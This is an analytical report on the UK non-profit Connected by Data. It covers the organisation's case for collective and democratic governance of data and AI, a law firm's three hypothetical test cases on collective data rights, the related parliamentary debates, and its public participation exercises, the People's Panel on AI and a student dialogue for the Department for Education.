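# Connected by Data's theory of change: collective and democratic governance of data and AI

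## Why Connected by Data says individual consent is not enough

Connected by Data is a small non-profit in the United Kingdom that campaigns for communities to have a powerful say in decisions about data and AI. Jeni Tennison, a data specialist who had worked at the Open Data Institute, founded it in March 2022 and still directs it. Its four core staff all work part time, according to its *Annual Report 2025–26*. Much of its money has come from foundations. Its *About us* lists $250,000 from the Omidyar Network and $275,000 from the Shuttleworth Foundation, which also paid for Tennison's time. Turnover reached roughly £400,000 a year. Tennison gave the organisation a maximum life of three to five years when she set it up, and *Why we're winding up in 2027* (Tennison, 2026) explained why she was keeping to that.

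### The case against leaving it to individuals

Data governance means deciding how to collect, structure, use and share data. In one approach, called notice and consent, an organisation tells a person how it will use their data, and the person agrees or refuses. Most people encounter this in cookie banners and terms and conditions. *We need a more collective approach to data governance* (Tennison, 2022) begins with Tennison setting up a new email account and choosing which of Google's "smart features" to switch on. Although she works on data professionally, she could not work out what her choice would mean for the people she wrote to, or whether it would strengthen Google's position in the market.

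Individual consent falls short partly because data is rarely about one person. DNA is the plainest example, since anyone who gives a sample also gives away information about their relatives. *Connected by data*, Tennison's post launching the organisation, adds the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data about Facebook users through a quiz their friends had taken. That case supports her argument less well, because a stricter form of individual consent, requiring Facebook to ask each friend separately, would have stopped much of the collection. A similar rule would work for DNA only if every relative could veto every test.

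Profiling is more common and harder to escape. A bank considering a loan used to look mainly at the applicant's own record. Tennison says organisations now make predictions from what similar people have done. Withholding data is a poor defence because, as Duncan (2023) notes in *Data protection beyond data rights*, a company can infer the preferences of someone who opts out by comparing them with people who share their features. The bank can reject an applicant largely because of other people's data, which the applicant was never in a position to consent to.

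Tennison draws on the law scholar Salomé Viljoen's paper *A relational theory of data governance*, which separates the "vertical" relation between a person and whoever collects their data from the "horizontal" relations among people whom the data groups together. Consent deals with the vertical relation. The horizontal relations include people who supplied no data but are still affected. They belong to the affected community, which is everyone a data or AI system affects, whether or not it uses data about them. Data protection law concentrates on the data subject, the identifiable living person whom personal data is about.

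Some harm is also invisible to any one person. If an insurer charges one ethnic group more than another, each customer sees only their own quote, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many quotes. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguishes individual harm caused by AI from collective and societal harm. Collective harm damages the interests of a group, even if some members escape it. Societal harm damages an interest of society at large, such as equality or democratic institutions. A legal system that waits for injured individuals to complain has two problems. People may not know that an AI system has affected them (the knowledge gap), and the harm to each person may be too small to support a claim, however large the total (the threshold).

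Tennison's examples of societal harm vary in strength. She mentions micro-targeted advertising in the Brexit referendum and in Donald Trump's election, but says only that people have argued about how much difference it made. She also says that digital technology produces about 3.7% of carbon emissions, but that figure covers far more than decisions about data. Insurance is a better example. Once insurers can price each customer separately, they pool less risk, and no customer can reverse this by making careful choices about their own data.

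Tennison also relies on *The Myth of Individual Control*, a 2021 paper by Kröger, Lutz and Ullrich, which maps the obstacles people face when choosing. People are short of time and knowledge, and they have cognitive biases. Data processing is complex and opaque. Companies steer users with "dark patterns" (interfaces designed to produce the answer the company wants), offer money or discounts for agreement, or set non-negotiable terms for services that people depend on. Clearer privacy notices would help with the first few of these obstacles but not with non-negotiable terms.

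Tennison also cites two polls. In one, 73% of Americans said that companies collecting information to target advertising was an unjustified use of private information. In the other, only 30% of respondents trusted the government to use personal data about them ethically. The polls are good evidence that people dislike the present arrangement but weak evidence for a collective alternative, since someone who distrusts the government may well want more individual control.

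### Why ownership would not fix it

After Cambridge Analytica, several prominent voices called for more individual control over data. The musician will.i.am said that people need to own their data, and the *Financial Times* argued that privacy rights require data ownership. Tennison rejects the idea, though she grants that it is attractive. In her view, it draws effort and investment into personal data stores, where each person keeps and manages their own records. It also encourages services that pay people for their data, which makes privacy a luxury for those who can afford not to sell, and it splits up the power that people would have if they acted together. Her point about shared data suggests a further objection, that ownership is hard to assign when several people could claim the same genome or email exchange.

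Her preferred comparison is food safety. People decide for themselves whether to eat raw cookie dough, but nobody expects shoppers to check their dinner for plastic. Collective data governance would work similarly. It would take the interests of groups into account and give the people affected a joint say in decisions, and individuals would still make their own choices within the limits those decisions set.

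The collective approach is less distinct from data ownership than Tennison's launch post implies. Duncan studied data intermediaries, bodies that stand between people and the organisations that collect data about them, including data trusts, data cooperatives and data unions. Some of these bargain for cash payments for the right to commercialise their members' data. Tennison counts trusts, unions and cooperatives among the promising collective institutions. So a collective approach can also end in selling data, though the group has more bargaining power than an individual seller.

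### The 2022 theory of change

A theory of change is an organisation's written account of how it expects its activities to lead to the results it wants. Connected by Data's *Theory of change*, dated 18 August 2022, argues that organisations watch people too closely, that unaccountable data practices harm societies and economies, and that some public benefits of data go unrealised. It attributes these problems to a public that has no story about data except privacy and ownership, communities that feel powerless, organisations that have no established models to copy, and policymakers who do not know how or why to regulate for collective governance.

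The campaign was to address these gaps by changing public narrative, practice and policy. To change the narrative, the organisation would place stories in the media and work alongside communities, so that journalists stopped putting the burden on the individual and communities felt able to demand a say. To change practice, it would collect examples of participatory governance and build a network of practitioners, so that organisations adopted such methods and their technical staff carried them out. To change policy, it would supply evidence and wording, so that politicians passed laws to "enable, encourage and enforce" collective governance. If all this happened, communities would have a powerful say and data would serve "a just, equitable and sustainable world". The organisation's examples of this final impact include refugees who can use services without fearing misuse of their data, and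 health researchers who find new treatments while keeping participants' trust.

The routes depend on one another, since according to the document, policy and practice cannot change unless the narrative does too. It is less clear how the practice route leads from its early partners to the final impact. The organisation planned to begin "where the doors are open", with cooperatives, charities and frontline public bodies, yet the problem it describes includes monopolistic data collection, and it hopes to disrupt data monopolies. A cooperative puts no pressure on Amazon by consulting its members well. Only law is likely to do that, and Tennison had said at the launch that participatory methods "lack teeth", because an organisation can convene a citizens' jury and then ignore it. The plan therefore depends heavily on the policy route, where a staff of four has the least control over events. That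 route's first target was the UK's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, and it also includes the proposed collective data rights, which groups could use over systems that affect them.

What would count as success inside an organisation? Tennison, in *Effective Data Governance*, sets five tests:

- Collective: the process considers interests that people share, as well as those of individual data subjects and of the organisations that hold the data.
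- Democratic: the people and communities affected have ultimate control.
- Participatory: those people take part directly, and the process makes room for the marginalised.
- Deliberative: participants weigh evidence and differing views before they reach a conclusion.
- Powerful: the process changes what organisations do with data, which requires transparency, outside scrutiny, and routes for appeal and redress.

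She concedes that participation and deliberation take a lot of resources, and that their scale should match the importance of the decision. The democratic test requires ultimate control, which is more than the "powerful say" in the organisation's slogan. A public panel whose advice a ministry happens to follow has a powerful say but not ultimate control.

### Where the argument is weaker

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK law derived from it, consent is only one of several lawful grounds for using personal data. Without consent, a hospital can share records to save a life, the state can require people to fill in the census, and a company can use data for its "legitimate interests" if these outweigh the individual's privacy interests.

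Tennison knows this and treats the first two as collective decisions that democracies have already made, however imperfectly. Her complaint about legitimate interests seems stronger than her complaint about consent, and is mainly about who decides when consent is not needed. The organisation itself weighs its interests against the individual's, and the test leaves out everyone else's. She proposed widening the test to include community and societal interests, bringing community representatives into the decision, and requiring organisations to be open about the process and the result.

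At a strategy day in late May 2022, Jonathan Smith, who had just joined as advocacy and campaign director, asked how collective data governance would deal with unfair personalised pricing, in which a seller uses data about customers to charge them different prices. Tennison gave a three-part answer in *Weeknotes*. First, the unfairness shows only when someone compares the prices different communities pay, so people can address it only collectively. Second, individuals make poor decisions about data, and a collective body should be wiser and better informed. Third, what counts as "fair" is debatable, so the people affected should decide, rather than the company that profits.

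The point about fairness is the best of these, because it gives a reason for public participation in particular. A regulator with the power to demand sales records could compare prices without consulting anybody. The claim that collective bodies would be wiser is a hope that only trials can confirm. Nothing in the answer makes the seller change its prices. In the same notes, Tennison looked for someone who could, considering in turn companies' chief data officers, the Information Commissioner's Office (the UK's data protection regulator), the ministry behind it, the EU and the large technology firms. She concluded that there was "no one locus of power". The theory of change that followed in August does not include personalised pricing among its example impacts.

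None of this requires people to give up their individual rights. Duncan finds that proposals for data intermediaries generally aim to complement those rights. An intermediary can help its members exercise their rights under the GDPR and negotiate terms for all of them at once. The EU's Data Governance Act, which took effect in September 2023, gives such bodies legal recognition. Individual and collective approaches can therefore work together, but intermediaries cover less ground than Tennison wants because they act for their members. The loan applicant whom a bank judges on strangers' records may not belong to one, and neither may a worker whose employer buys software trained elsewhere. The two approaches can also conflict. If a community votes to share its health records for research and one member objects, either the member or the community has to give way. Tennison's formula of individual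 choice within collective bounds does not specify where the bounds should lie.

### From data to AI, and to closure

When Tennison made her plans in late 2021, people were debating how to use personal and other data for public benefit, after a pandemic in which governments had relied on sensitive records about health, travel and finances. She assumed that think tanks and researchers had already supplied the evidence and arguments for collective governance, and that a short campaign could get them adopted in policy and practice. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about six months after the organisation began operating. Attention then shifted to the data that companies use to train generative AI, and to the effects on creative and other workers. In March 2026, she wrote that there was "very little hard evidence about anything" and wide disagreement about what to do. Much of her 2021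 assumption therefore no longer held, because the campaign she had planned depended on settled findings.

The core of the argument carried over fairly well to AI. A model trained on the writing of millions of people is an extreme case of processing data in aggregate, and it can change an illustrator's working life regardless of what that illustrator agreed to. The argument fits copyright less well, because a novelist who objects to AI training on her books is usually claiming ownership, which is the framing Tennison had set out to displace. *Governance Board* (Macaulay, 2025), the minutes of a meeting on 24 September 2025, lists a shift from personal data to copyright among the big changes of the previous three years.

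The organisation's stated vision now covers decisions about "data and AI", while its mission still refers to "collective and open data governance". In 2025–26, Connected by Data worked mainly on worker power and on AI in public services, particularly education. By November 2026 Tennison had moved further from the starting point. Connected by Data's *AI and trust in relational public services* (2026) is about people who receive an AI-written message where they would expect one from a human, and it points out that no norm or rule obliges the sender to say that AI wrote it. That problem has little to do with consent to the use of personal data, but the paper shares the 2022 work's attention to the person on the receiving end.

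The public narrative proved hard to shift. Connected by Data's *Reflections from an Expo Booth* (2026) describes a stand at a United Nations AI fair in Geneva in July 2026, where staff promoted a "Citizens' Track", a formal place for the public in international talks on AI. A few visitors thought they were selling software to track people's citizenship status. One trade fair is weak evidence, but the board had also heard in September 2025 that the message was complex and that staff still had to persuade people that public engagement was worthwhile at all.

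The closure is poor evidence for or against the theory, because Tennison planned it from the start. She expected the problem to change between 2021 and 2026 and wanted a fixed point to rethink. She also says that the fixed term eased the pressure to chase money and allowed for an orderly ending, and that she prefers starting things to maintaining them. But some funders turned down projects that the organisation would have completed before it closed, because it would not be around afterwards.

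At the September 2025 meeting, the board broadly agreed that Connected by Data would not continue in its current form without Tennison. The Macaulay minutes record high confidence that others, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, would carry on the policy work. The expected gap was in campaigning and public narrative, for which the organisation had no dedicated funding. The 2022 document had treated this route as a condition for the other two.

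The board left open whether a successor might use the legal entity. In March 2026 Tennison named three possibilities: a host for shared initiatives such as the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium, a loose umbrella for independent practitioners, or a programme to support grassroots groups that campaign on data and AI. That summer Macaulay reported in *Weeknotes* that the team had drafted a proposal for the board's September meeting. Connected by Data does not appear to have announced the outcome by early December 2026.

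## Collective data rights: three test cases in UK law

Connected by Data commissioned AWO, a law firm and consultancy, to analyse whether UK laws on equality, consumers, competition and public bodies already give enough protection to groups harmed by an algorithm. If they do, the UK has little need for the collective data rights that Connected by Data proposes. AWO finished its analysis in October 2023, and Tennison (2024) used it in *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights* to work out which rights are missing.

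AWO examined three hypothetical systems. Each had to be plausible in the near future, largely automated, and harmful in a way that was "unarguably wrong or unjust". None could use personal data about the people it affected, so those people were not data subjects and data protection law gave them no rights. For each system, AWO asked whether the community could shape or stop it, whether people could get redress for harm, and whether they would know enough about the system to do either.

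The scenarios were chosen because they are harmful and fall outside data protection law, so they can reveal gaps in the law but not how often those gaps affect people. The answers are also lawyers' opinions on invented facts and have not been tested in court.

### Police patrols

In the policing case, London's Metropolitan Police adopts a tool that predicts where offences such as drug or knife possession are most likely. It uses only anonymised statistics on past crimes and arrests. Officers patrol the areas it selects and actively use their stop-and-search powers there. Patrols increase in neighbourhoods with high recorded arrest rates, where the share of ethnic minority residents is also well above the national average. Past arrests partly reflect where the police chose to look, so the tool is likely to entrench old biases.

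The main legal constraint is the Public Sector Equality Duty, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the effects of their activities on equality. The Met must consider the effect on minority residents and keep doing so as new evidence arrives. It may also breach the duty if no human oversees the tool's recommendations. But the duty does not dictate the result, so once the Met has considered the effect properly, it can lawfully keep sending a disproportionate number of patrols to the same streets.

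Residents have little influence over that decision. The government's 2020 *Data Ethics Framework* encouraged public bodies to involve the people affected, but it was voluntary. Residents may not learn that the tool exists, because the Met does not have to publish its equality assessment and can refuse freedom of information requests about how it allocates patrols. Much of the underlying crime data is public, so residents could download it without knowing what the police use it for.

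Individuals or local groups who did find out could seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. They would have to bring the case within three months of the tool's introduction or of a specific decision, and would need at least £20,000 to £30,000 even if the court capped their liability for costs. Winning would bring no compensation and might not change where the patrols go. The deadline may be the worst obstacle because, as Tennison points out, errors and biases may become apparent only months or years after a system starts.

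Individual data rights would not necessarily have solved this. Tennison cites a real example, the Met's Gangs Matrix, a database of gang-related activity. The musician Awate Suleiman spent more than 30 months trying to find out whether he was on it. The police told him he was not, but only after he had started legal proceedings. He was asking about his own data, where individual rights should be strongest.

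### Rail fares and blocked posts

In the rail case, a train company uses anonymised capacity data to change its fares by the hour. Fares rise sharply at rush hour and around major events, which is hardest on people with low incomes and fixed shifts. Passengers have no more say in whether the system is introduced than the Londoners in the policing case, but they have a much better chance of redress.

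Train companies usually have a natural monopoly in their area, and competition law prohibits a dominant company from charging excessive prices. One passenger can bring a claim before the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court, on behalf of everyone affected except those who opt out. Because the total damages can be large, outside investors are often willing to fund the case.

Suppose a faulty algorithm overcharges 50,000 commuters by 20p a journey, and each makes 400 journeys a year. Each commuter loses £80, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If people had to opt in to a collective claim and 2% did so, the claim would be worth £80,000, and legal costs could easily exceed that. An opt-out claim would be worth £4 million, less £80 for each person who opted out.

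Claimants would still have to show that the prices were excessive. The company could probably defend ordinary surge pricing as a proportionate way to spread demand, even if it affected some groups more than others. Passengers would also have to notice the overcharging, and few know what a normal fare is when fares change by the hour. The Competition and Markets Authority could investigate. Tennison acknowledges that rail is a special case because the companies are heavily regulated. A pub or an online shop with many competitors could change its prices in the same way but would have no dominant position to abuse.

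In the content moderation case, a social media company introduces a tool that blocks posts it scores as risky. The tool also blocks legitimate LGBTQ+ content and criticism of governments, and it makes more mistakes in languages other than English. Only the person who posted can appeal, and the process is slow. People who would have wanted to read a blocked post lose something too, but they have no decision to appeal against and may never know the post existed.

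The Online Safety Act 2023 requires large platforms to assess how their systems affect freedom of expression and to publish the assessments. It also created super-complaints, which let approved organisations take a problem affecting many people to Ofcom, the communications regulator. However, the Act pushes platforms to remove harmful material, and AWO judged its limits on excessive removal "relatively weak". A discrimination claim in court would be too risky and expensive to be realistic.

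Tennison, in *AWO Report*, sums up the legal findings as weaker protection for people who are not data subjects, gaps where harm is indirect or diffuse, and barriers to justice caused by secrecy and limits on who can sue. The affected community could not stop the system in any of the three cases. The cases differed greatly in redress, where the rail passengers were better off because competition law already had a procedure for group claims. This supports extending such procedures to other areas of law more strongly than it supports giving communities rights over data itself. Group claims would also do less for people whom the police stop repeatedly, because their main loss is not a sum of money that would attract an investor.

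### Eight possible rights

Tennison derives eight possible rights from the cases and rates how feasible each would be to put into law.

| Right | When it applies | Feasibility | Suggested starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community control over data | Before use | Low | Local sensor data; Indigenous data |
| Groups can supply data for decisions | Before use | Medium | Environmental data; official statistics |
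| Consultation during impact assessment | Before use | High | Public sector systems |
| Independent review of decisions | After use begins | Medium | Regulators that want more investigatory powers |
| Redress for group harms | After use begins | High | Online safety law |
| Information about systems | Throughout | High | Public sector systems |
| Explanation of decisions about communities | Throughout | Medium | Public sector systems |
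| Access to the data a system uses | Throughout | Low | Naming the data sets |

She would start with the three rated high. Impact assessments (structured reviews of a system's likely effects) would cover harm to communities and society, and organisations would have to consult everyone affected. Groups could seek redress where each person's loss is too small to pursue alone. Organisations would also have to disclose more about all their data and AI systems, especially the systems' collective effects.

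All three are sensible first steps that build on existing practice, but they leave the final decision with the organisation that runs the system. The Met could consult residents, publish its assessment and still send the patrols. Community control comes closest to the "ultimate control" that Tennison's own democratic test requires, but she rates it low because organisations would resist it and "community" is hard to define.

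Tennison herself points out a further difficulty with community control. A law could require organisations to get a community's consent before using data that affects it, with the same exceptions that data protection law makes to individual consent. But the rule would then apply to none of the three cases. Police patrols would be exempt as a public task and content moderation as a legal obligation, and the rail company could claim a legitimate interest in evening out demand. Without the exceptions, a neighbourhood could veto police plans to patrol it, which few governments would accept.

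### Who speaks for the community?

The best-known objections come from Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University. His *Collective Data Rights and Their Possible Abuse* (2023) warns of "unjust collectivities", a phrase he takes from the political theorist Michael Freeman. A group right requires someone to decide who belongs to the group, and that person can leave out the minorities the right was meant to help. Lubin's main example is China, which defends its surveillance of the Uyghur minority by appealing to national sovereignty, itself a kind of collective right. He also asks how outsiders could object to an authoritarian state's control of data once the law accepted that each national community may set its own rules.

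Lubin also worries that advocates present collective rights as a rival to individual ones, making lawmakers feel they must choose between them. The universal minimum that protects each person could then disappear. He concludes that collective rights should supplement the individual model.

The two sides hardly disagree on this second point. Tennison cites MyData's *In this together* (2023), which Connected by Data helped to write and which treats individual and collective strategies as complementary. She adds that collective rights deal poorly with individual harm.

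Tennison's reply about minorities is less complete. She argues that data and AI usually work best for the majority, and that people call for collective rights so that minorities can protect themselves. But Lubin already grants that the advocates mean well, and he worries about who will use the rights later. In the policing case, a borough-wide vote might well favour more patrols because many residents feel safer with them, and the young men whom officers stop would lose out.

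The way she divides up the rights is a better answer. She wants the whole community involved in decisions made before a system is used, with specific protection for minorities. Once the system is in use, she wants the barriers low enough for small and poorly funded groups to complain or sue. A right to complain does not let a majority overrule anyone, so Lubin's objection has much less force against it than against community control.

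Who may represent a community remains an open question. Indigenous nations, whose claims to govern data about their people and land inspired much of this work, often have recognised bodies that can act for them, but the passengers on a railway line do not. Tennison looks at neighbourhood planning in England, where a parish council or an open local forum can speak for an area, and at arrangements that require public bodies to negotiate with unions. She also describes a 2020 proposal by an Indian government committee for "data trustees", public or non-profit bodies that could request valuable data on a community's behalf. The trustees would have had no power to act against harmful uses, and India did not adopt the plan.

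### What Parliament did

Connected by Data had begun lobbying on the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill well before AWO reported. The Conservative government introduced the bill in July 2022 and replaced it with a second version in March 2023. By August 2022, Tennison was arguing in Connected by Data's *jeni weeknotes* (2022) that "decision subjects", the people an automated decision affects, should have rights whether or not the decision uses their data.

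Tennison (2023) put that request to MPs, along with several others, in *Data Protection and Digital Information (No.2) Bill*. Under these proposals, organisations and ministers would have to consider the public interest when deciding how data could be used. Organisations would consult the people likely to be affected by high-risk uses and publish their assessments. Unions and consumer groups would be able to complain about misuse of data without first finding a named victim.

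In the committee debate on 16 May 2023 (Parallel Parliament, 2023), Labour's Stephanie Peacock proposed giving decision subjects the same rights as data subjects over automated decisions. She used Connected by Data's example of a police patrol route, which affects residents and visitors whose data was not used to choose it. The minister, John Whittingdale, rejected the argument, replying that such people were already data subjects because anyone an organisation makes a decision about must be identifiable.

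As Peacock said, that reply works for a job applicant but not for the patrol route, where nobody needs to be identifiable. But her amendment defined a decision subject as "an identifiable individual", so it might not have covered those residents either. In written evidence two days earlier, Connected by Data had recommended a broader definition that covered any living person for whom a decision is significant.

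The committee rejected the amendment by 10 votes to 7 (Woodhouse and Conway, 2023, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill*). It also voted 9 to 6 against requiring the data protection regulator to consider decision subjects, and accepted none of Labour's amendments to the data protection part of the Bill.

Members of the House of Lords took up several of these ideas in 2024. The ODI, Tennison's former employer, welcomed amendments to include group and societal effects in impact assessments and to strengthen consultation with affected communities. According to Parliament's amendment paper, Baroness Kidron proposed legal recognition for a "data community", a body to which people could assign their data rights. This would have determined who could speak for the group, but only for data subjects who had joined it, and the people in AWO's scenarios would have had no data rights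 to assign.

None of this became law, because the Bill fell when Parliament was dissolved before the 2024 general election. Connected by Data's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* lists the briefings, evidence and draft amendments the organisation supplied to MPs and peers over those two years.

Labour won the election and introduced its own Data (Use and Access) Bill, which left out the rights for decision subjects that the party had proposed in opposition. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, told the Lords that the provisions on automated decisions were very similar to those in the old Bill, as Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Clement-Jones contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Bill* records. In December 2024, peers debated an amendment requiring organisations to assess "collective and societal harms", consult affected communities and publish the results. The amendment's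 terms, set out in Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024), are close to the first step in Tennison's report.

The Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025 without that amendment and without rights for decision subjects or recognition for data communities. Under the Act, people can contest a significant automated decision and ask for human intervention in it, but only if they are data subjects and the decision is based at least partly on personal data. Those safeguards would not apply in any of AWO's three cases.

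The law on "legitimate interests" moved away from the wider test that Tennison had proposed. The Act lists "recognised" interests, such as crime prevention, for which an organisation does not have to weigh its interests against the individual's. Connected by Data and other campaign groups had supported an attempt in the Lords to remove this provision.

The campaigners did avoid one loss when the 2025 Act left data protection impact assessments alone, so organisations should still seek data subjects' views where appropriate. The old Bill would have replaced the assessments and dropped the provision for consulting the people concerned. But an election and a change of government ended that Bill, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying contributed.

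Super-complaints have advanced further, through the separate Online Safety Act. When Tennison wrote in 2024, the government had not yet decided who could make one. Regulations have since required organisations to meet several criteria, including representing users or the public and being independent of the platforms, and the procedure opened on 31 December 2025. An LGBTQ+ organisation that qualified could now take a pattern of wrongful blocking to Ofcom. But a complaint about a single company must be particularly important or affect a particularly large number of people, and the procedure offers no compensation. It also covers only online services, so it would not help with police patrols or rail fares.

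### Influence through guidance

Connected by Data has had more visible success with government guidance. In 2025–26 it commented on a draft of the government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, the successor to the voluntary framework in the policing case. By its own account, its feedback led to an emphasis throughout the document on participation by the public, civil society and workers.

The revised framework is still guidance. No statute obliges a public body to follow it, so a police force would not break the law merely by ignoring it, and residents could not use it to claim redress. Private companies such as the train operator and the social media platform are outside its intended audience. The framework may still matter in practice, because an official who already wants to consult people can cite it to a reluctant manager.

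Tennison now also chairs the Responsible AI Advisory Panel at the Government Digital Service, the central government's digital unit. Her colleague Adam Cantwell-Corn represents the Trades Union Congress on it. Both can regularly advise government through the panel, but officials are free to reject its recommendations.

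## Public participation: the People's Panel on AI and the student dialogue

Connected by Data's theory of change also depends on showing that public participation works in practice. Two of its exercises allow a fair test of this. In November 2023 it organised the People's Panel on AI, whose members spent four days reviewing a week of AI events. In the second, two years later, over 1,000 students in England told the Department for Education what they thought about AI in the classroom.

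The case for participation usually starts with legitimacy, the idea that people who have to live with a decision should have some part in making it. They also know things that developers do not. According to Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public*, the sociologist Karen Gregory told a 2024 conference that a delivery rider in Edinburgh can point out every pothole in the city but has no way to pass that knowledge to regulators. At the same event, Helena Hollis of Connected by Data said that asking what AI can do invites only certain people to answer, whereas anybody can say what sort of life they want.

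Governments tend to be more interested in trust. In *What the UK Thinks About AI*, the Tony Blair Institute draws on a 2025 survey of 3,727 UK adults and warns that low trust could slow the use of beneficial AI. This argument needs some care, because a government that consults people to speed up adoption may not want to hear that they would rather do without the technology.

### Eleven people beside a summit

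The UK hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Representatives of more than 20 countries met behind closed doors. That week the consultancy Milltown Partners ran the AI Fringe, a series of public events on a wider range of subjects. Connected by Data had only six weeks to design and deliver a citizens' panel for the Fringe.

The panel used sortition, a lottery for choosing participants that is usually balanced to reflect the population. In *People's Panel on AI*, Tim Davies, Connected by Data's research and practice director, writes that the Sortition Foundation selected 12 people. Eleven people took part in the final recommendations.

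Members attended Fringe sessions at the British Library, tried generative AI tools and followed news from the summit. KCESP, a Cambridge centre for ethics and science, ran a session where they questioned AI researchers about health, work, creativity and truth. Facilitators from the social research firm Hopkins Van Mil then helped them agree on seven recommendations, which Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, sets out in full:

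1. A global governing body for AI that includes citizens and the global south.
2. A UK system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions.
3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI across society.
4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, perhaps with a training fund that employers pay into.
5. A continued national conversation, including keeping the Panel.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of AI that serves human needs.
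7. Transparency, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that investigators could open when things go wrong.

Most of these are so broad that few people at the event would have opposed them. The training fund and the flight recorder are more useful because somebody could act on them. The Panel also set red lines, which Davies (2023) lists in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*. For instance, members did not want AI to replace judges or jurors, or to increase inequality. They thought the week's events had paid too little attention to climate change, the power of technologists and the harm that AI already does through social media.

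The Panel's organisers say in the AI Fringe report on the week that eleven people cannot represent a country, and that members did not agree on everything. Choosing members by lottery does not remove self-selection either, since people who can spend four days in London differ from those who cannot. The organisers argue that a panel serves a different purpose from a survey. Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who advised on the project, said that surveys capture the attitudes of large numbers of people, while deliberation suits questions that involve trade-offs. That seems right, but it means that nobody should treat the seven recommendations as a measure of public opinion.

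The organisers also chose which sessions the members saw. A facilitator reported that several members left with fewer fears and a more positive attitude to AI, which could be because they had spent a week among people who work on it. But the members also questioned why the UK was not developing stronger binding law and wanted penalties for companies that broke it, so they do not seem to have simply adopted the attitudes of the people around them.

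Connected by Data argues that a panel like this takes up a small share of an event's total budget. That is plausible for an international summit, but less so for a town council that wants to consult residents about one piece of software.

### What the Panel changed

The Panel presented its recommendations on 3 November, the day after the summit ended, which was too late to affect what governments agreed there. At the 2024 conference, James Scott, an adviser in the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, said that engagement is often superficial and so late that the key decisions have already been made.

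People from techUK (the technology industry's trade body), Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google responded at the presentation. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, called it the most important event of his week. Davies asked the audience which recommendations they would champion, but he could not hold anyone to an answer. techUK invited two Panel members to open its Digital Ethics Summit that December. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) reports that the Panel also kept meeting online every month, which the organisers had not planned.

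A clearer result of the People's Panel was a commission from Public Voices in AI, a £1 million research programme that the University of Sheffield led from April 2024 to March 2025. Because the People's Panel had gone well, the programme asked Connected by Data to run an advisory panel. Its six members already had experience of public engagement on AI and were not newly selected by lottery. Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI* describes six meetings, at which members suggested communities that the research had missed and, in November 2024, commented on officials' early ideas for a new digital centre of government. This is evidence that the members had access to government, but not that the officials changed their designs.

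In the University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions*, the researchers say that the panel's advice led them to publish their findings as a webtoon, a comic that people read by scrolling down a phone. The format became the basis of "Let's Talk AI", a public awareness campaign that the university launched in spring 2026. Margaret Colling, a retired librarian from Morecambe who sat on the People's Panel, is the campaign's public face and came up with the idea of putting the comics on bus stops.

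Susan Oman, the Sheffield lecturer who leads the campaign, sees a "clear line of impact" from the People's Panel to the campaign. The Panel did influence it, but mainly through Colling. The University of Sheffield's *Let's Talk AI launches* lists Colling's passion, Oman's research and the artist's work among the campaign's inspirations, but not the Panel's recommendations. The campaign fits the third recommendation, on awareness. So far it is a pilot in three places, and both women are still asking the government to back it. There appears to be no comparable link between the Panel and a government decision about how to regulate AI.

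By Tennison's five tests, the Panel was participatory and deliberative, and its members thought about groups as well as themselves. It had little power, and it was not democratic in her sense because its members controlled nothing. Connected by Data accepts part of this, saying that such reviews may not let the public make decisions but can give them influence.

### A workshop in a box

The student dialogue had a better chance of influence because the Department for Education (DfE) asked for it. The DfE was planning an international summit on generative AI in education for January 2026 and wanted students' views beforehand, so it commissioned Connected by Data to write a kit that teachers could use with students aged 10 to 18.

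Connected by Data's *Generative AI in Education* (2025) offers teachers a 100-minute or a 50-minute session. Students first hear a short introduction to generative AI. They discuss the benefits and problems of different tools, work through sheets on issues such as environmental impact, and learn who decides how these systems behave. They then vote on a series of statements and can write or draw their own response. In the short session, students spend 25 minutes discussing tools and issues and 10 minutes voting, so they can deliberate in much less depth than the Panel did over four days.

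Between 1 November and 15 December 2025, teachers and group leaders in 23 settings ran over 50 workshops. The settings were a mix of urban and rural, but all had volunteered, and schools already interested in AI may have been more likely to do so. The kit made it cheap to reach 1,000 people, partly because teachers did the work that paid facilitators had done for the Panel.

Students voted on Polis, an online tool where people agree or disagree with short statements and can add their own. Davies's *Generative AI in Education* reports the results by group, not by student. The strongest result was near-unanimous support for officially checking and approving AI tools before schools use them, even if this delays access to the latest models. A clear majority of groups agreed that AI tutors should never talk to pupils about personal issues such as friendships or family problems. On whether students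 should sometimes have to use AI against their wishes, 50% of groups said no, 39% said yes and 10% were unsure.

These percentages hide disagreement within each class. If a class votes as one, a narrow split counts the same as a unanimous view. The results on data are even weaker. Most groups opposed loosening the limits on the data educational AI can use, but Davies noticed students taking "personal data" to mean their name and address, not their marks or past work.

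Whoever writes the statements can also steer the outcome, and Connected by Data and the DfE developed the first ten together. As safeguards, students could add statements, and outside reviewers, including the children's rights groups 5Rights Foundation and Defend Digital Me, checked drafts of the kit. The guide told teachers that wanting more AI in education and rejecting it entirely were both legitimate positions. It was less balanced about what AI can do. Its sample answers to "What can't AI do?" included common-sense reasoning and true creativity. People disputed both answers in 2025, and they look more doubtful now.

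### Did the students shape the standards?

The DfE published its updated product safety standards on 19 January 2026, the day of the summit. They set out for suppliers what an AI product should do to be safe for use in education. Connected by Data claims in its annual report that the students' deliberation "directly shaped" the standards. In the same report, Fay Skevington, a DfE official, says that students' views "directly informed" them.

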